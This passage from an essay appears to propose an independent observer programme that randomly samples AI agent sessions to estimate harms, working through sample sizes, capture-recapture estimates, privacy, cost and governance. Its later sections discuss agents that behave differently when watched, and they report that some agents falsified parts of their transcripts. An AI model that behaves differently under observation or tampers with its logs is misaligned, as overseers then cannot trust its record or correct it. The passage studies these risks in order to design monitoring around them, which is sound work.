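The comparison approximates the do-nothing baseline, but the observer needs a way to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. If the agent works through Priya's account, the drive records its deletions as hers, so each agent should have its own account. Even then, file lists would be a poor way to check a busy booking database, where customers make thousands of legitimate changes during a session. The observer would need the database's record of changes.

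### Hearing from affected parties

File lists do not cover harm outside the deployer's system, such as a volunteer's wasted afternoon or a renter's missing booking. The programme therefore needs a way for anyone affected to report harm, even if they do not know that an agent was involved. Tom would report what he had lost, where it was and roughly when it disappeared. The programme would then check which sessions had touched that folder.

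The reporting channel matters more to Tom than the random sample does, because a programme that checks one session in a thousand will almost certainly miss Priya's. The sample helps the programme estimate how often agents cause harm, but it does little for any one victim.

Reports alone would give a poor estimate of the rate. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may not report if it takes too much effort or they do not know they can. A workshop participant expected most users to ignore automatic surveys unless they were unhappy. An agent that breaks into a system may also send no identifier, so another victim like Hugging Face might still not know whose agents had attacked it.

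### Who runs it

Neither developers nor deployers should control the programme. It could assign its own observers and charge developers a fee per session, much as the dolphin programme charges owners by vessel capacity. Developers could comment on the results but not edit them.

The Illinois audit gives developers more influence. The Senate's version bars financial ties between developer and auditor and forbids making payment depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to please the developer.

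The programme also has to decide what happens when it finds harm. If a single bad session can lead to a fine, deployers have a strong reason to hide or dispute it, but without any penalties developers have little reason to improve. A reasonable compromise is to publish each developer's overall rate of harm and base penalties on that rate rather than on individual sessions. This works only for harms common enough to measure well.

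### How many sessions to check

Suppose that agents run 10 million sessions a day and that one session in 100,000 does serious harm, or 100 a day. These figures are invented, and the real rate could be much higher or lower. By the formula used earlier for rare catches, the chance that 300,000 randomly chosen sessions include at least one harmful one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^300,000 ≈ 95%

A programme that samples 0.1 per cent of sessions checks 10,000 a day, or 300,000 in 30 days. If its reviewers miss half of the harms in those sessions, it needs 60 days.

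Measuring the rate would take much longer. In 30 days, the sample would include about three of the 3,000 serious harms, but it could easily include one or five. The table shows how long better estimates would take.

| Goal | Sessions needed | Days if reviewers recognise every harm | Days if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding at least one harm | 300,000 | 30 | 60 |
| Typical error of 25% | 1.6 million | 160 | 320 |
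| Typical error of 10% | 10 million | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The second column also assumes that reviewers recognise every harm. If they recognise only half, reviewing more days makes the estimate more precise but still 50 per cent too low, unless the programme knows how much they miss and corrects for it. The programme can estimate this by planting known harms in the reviewers' work. If they notice 50 of 100 staged deletions, their recognition rate is probably between 40 and 60 per cent. Staged harms may be easier to spot than real ones, so this test is likely to overstate the rate.

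The table covers all agents together. To compare five developers of equal size with the same precision, the programme would need five times as many sessions. For serious harms this rare, a yearly ranking of developers would mostly reflect chance.

### Harms on neither list

The programme can also estimate how many harms nobody has found, if it has two separate lists of harms. In another invented example, a search of the logs finds 60 incidents in a month, affected parties report 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The search therefore found 12 of the 40 reported incidents, or 30 per cent. If it also found 30 per cent of all incidents, the total is

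60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so about 112 are on neither. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by tagging some fish, releasing them, and seeing what share of the next catch carries a tag.

With only 12 matches, chance strongly affects the estimate. There could easily have been 9 matches, which would give a total of 267, or 15, which would give 160.

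The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one list does not change its chance of being on the other. This is doubtful for agents. A deleted production database is easy to find in a log and hard for its owner to overlook, so it tends to appear on both lists. That increases the number of matches and makes the estimate too low.

For example, suppose there are really 440 incidents, of which 40 are obvious and 400 are subtle.

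| Type of incident | True number | Found by log search | Reported by affected parties | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Subtle | 400 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 440 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

The totals are the same as before, so the calculation again gives 200, less than half the true number. If the programme could separate obvious incidents from subtle ones, it would get 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40 obvious incidents and 40 × 20 ÷ 2 = 400 subtle ones, both correct. The estimate for subtle incidents would still depend on two matches, and one more or one fewer would change it to 267 or 800.

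The estimate can also be too high. Suppose the developer contacts a customer as soon as the log search finds a problem, and the customer then sees no need to file a report. If 8 of the 12 matching reports are never filed for this reason, the estimate becomes 60 × 32 ÷ 4 = 480 instead of the correct 200. Failing to recognise that two entries describe the same incident also raises the estimate. The programme should therefore collect reports before developers tell customers what the search found, or at least record which came first.

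Some harms can never appear on one of the lists. If a maintainer's wasted hours aren't recorded in any log, the calculation leaves them out, however many maintainers complain. For most harms, I expect how obvious they are to matter most and the estimate to be too low, so 200 is better read as a rough minimum.

### Customers' privacy

Many companies would object to outsiders reading logs of what their agents do. Chan and co-authors report that some customers buy access to models on the condition that nobody logs their inputs or outputs. Logs may also count as personal data under European law. As people hand more of their work to agents, the logs reveal more about what those people do, and a government or company could misuse that information.

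The file comparison avoids part of this problem because it needs neither a transcript nor the contents of any file. It could run on the deployer's machines and send the programme only a summary, such as the number of files lost without a copy. An observer would need more detail only if the summary suggested harm. Chan's paper proposes several levels of access, from totals to records that identify people, with an independent adjudicator to approve requests for the most sensitive data.

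This isn't a complete answer. File names and owners can reveal a lot, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that even times and details in an incident report could identify a user. Observers would also miss harms that only the transcript could explain. But letting customers opt out would bias the sample if hospitals and banks refused more often than hobbyists. The programme should at least report how many sessions it could not check and at what kinds of organisation, and should not assume that those sessions resembled the rest.

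### Cost

Reviewing 10,000 sessions a day at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, which is a day's work for roughly 240 people working seven days a week. The EU's AI Office had 125 staff for all its duties in late 2025, according to Gardhouse and colleagues.

Software would have to do most of the reading. METR's review of OpenAI's agents used about $300 of computing per transcript, and at that price the daily sample would cost $3 million. Most sessions are far shorter than the ones METR reviewed. At $3 each, the bill would be about $11 million a year, or a third of a cent for every session that agents run. If the software passed 5 per cent of the sample to people, reviewing it would take about 83 hours a day, or 12 reviewers. The file lists might well cost more than the reading, because deployers would have to make them for every session, though they could leave out agents that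 can't change anything.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend saving money by monitoring risky uses more closely than others. They note that network security teams may log only one packet of data in a thousand, the same share as in this example. Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one of its safety filters from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flagged.

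Suppose that in the invented market, 5 per cent of sessions involve agents that can delete live data, and that these sessions cause 80 of the 100 serious harms a day. If the programme uses 8,000 of its 10,000 daily checks on them, it would come across about 1.3 harms a day instead of one every ten days, and would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one within three days.

The other 2,000 checks are still necessary because the programme might be wrong about which sessions are risky. But each check represents 4,750 sessions, so finding one harm among them would add 4,750 to the estimated total for a month in which the true total was 3,000. The programme should publish separate estimates for the two groups and warn clearly that the one based on these 2,000 checks is imprecise.

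### Agents that behave differently when watched

Gardhouse and colleagues write that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and act differently otherwise. They cite a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. Its title claims only that models often recognise a test, which they could do without changing their behaviour. Rao and colleagues also mention systems that seem to behave differently under monitoring, but are summarising other people's work. The evidence is enough to justify designing for the problem, but it doesn't show how common the problem is among deployed agents.

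The programme has an advantage over a fishery because an agent cannot detect a random draw that takes place after its session, whereas a tuna crew can see the observer on deck. The agent might notice the software listing files, but that happens in every session, so the agent can't use it to tell whether its session will be drawn. If agents behave better in all sessions because any one might be checked, the estimate is still right and people suffer less harm.

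Agents that tamper with the evidence are a more serious problem. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts in July, so the file lists should go to a machine that the agent cannot write to. An observer effect is also still possible, because the deployer's staff know which weeks the observers are there. A manager might give the agents easier work until the observers leave. The programme could compare affected parties' reports from watched and unwatched weeks, but serious harms are probably too rare for this comparison to detect much.

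### Harms without a species list

Fishery observers can mostly identify the species they record, such as silky sharks, even if they miscount them. Nobody has an equivalent list of side effects for agents. According to Rao and colleagues, "AI incident" has no clear definition, and each public incident database uses its own criteria.

The programme could begin by recording changes that two reviewers would usually agree on, and assess harm later. Examples are a file deleted with no surviving copy, a message sent to someone the user did not name, or a task left running after the session. The rest would go in an "other" category, which staff would regularly review for new types. Staff would also keep the original evidence from selected sessions so that they could reclassify old cases when they added a category. Otherwise, a harm might appear new only because its category was new.

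If reviewers disagree about what counts as serious, as they might about Tom's loss, the estimated rate depends on who reads the session. Two people should independently classify some of the same sessions, and the programme should publish how often they disagree.

Some harms don't show up in any single session. In an example from Chan's paper, an agent screens job applicants, interviews them and decides whom to hire. Each decision may look reasonable even if the agent systematically rejects one group. Finding this pattern requires comparing outcomes across many applicants, so neither the sample nor the file lists would reveal it.

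### Why sample if software can record everything?

A fishing vessel has to carry an observer because what happens at sea otherwise leaves no record. Software can store every command, and Anthropic has already searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins, so a reader may fairly ask why an observer programme would cover only one session in a thousand.

Searching all the logs is better than sampling them for finding rare harms that leave a clear trace, such as a break-in. Developers should do this where complete logs exist, and the programme should be able to check how they did it.

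But a search finds only what someone designed it to look for, and it can't cover records that a customer has forbidden or that another company holds. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that restrictions on what agents can do work only for failures people can predict, in response to the related objection that developers should restrict agents instead of monitoring them.

The sample can measure how much the search misses. With most checks on the riskier sessions, observers in the invented market would come across about 50 serious harms in 40 days. If they recognised all 50 and the developer's search had flagged only 30, the search would be missing about two in five serious harms.
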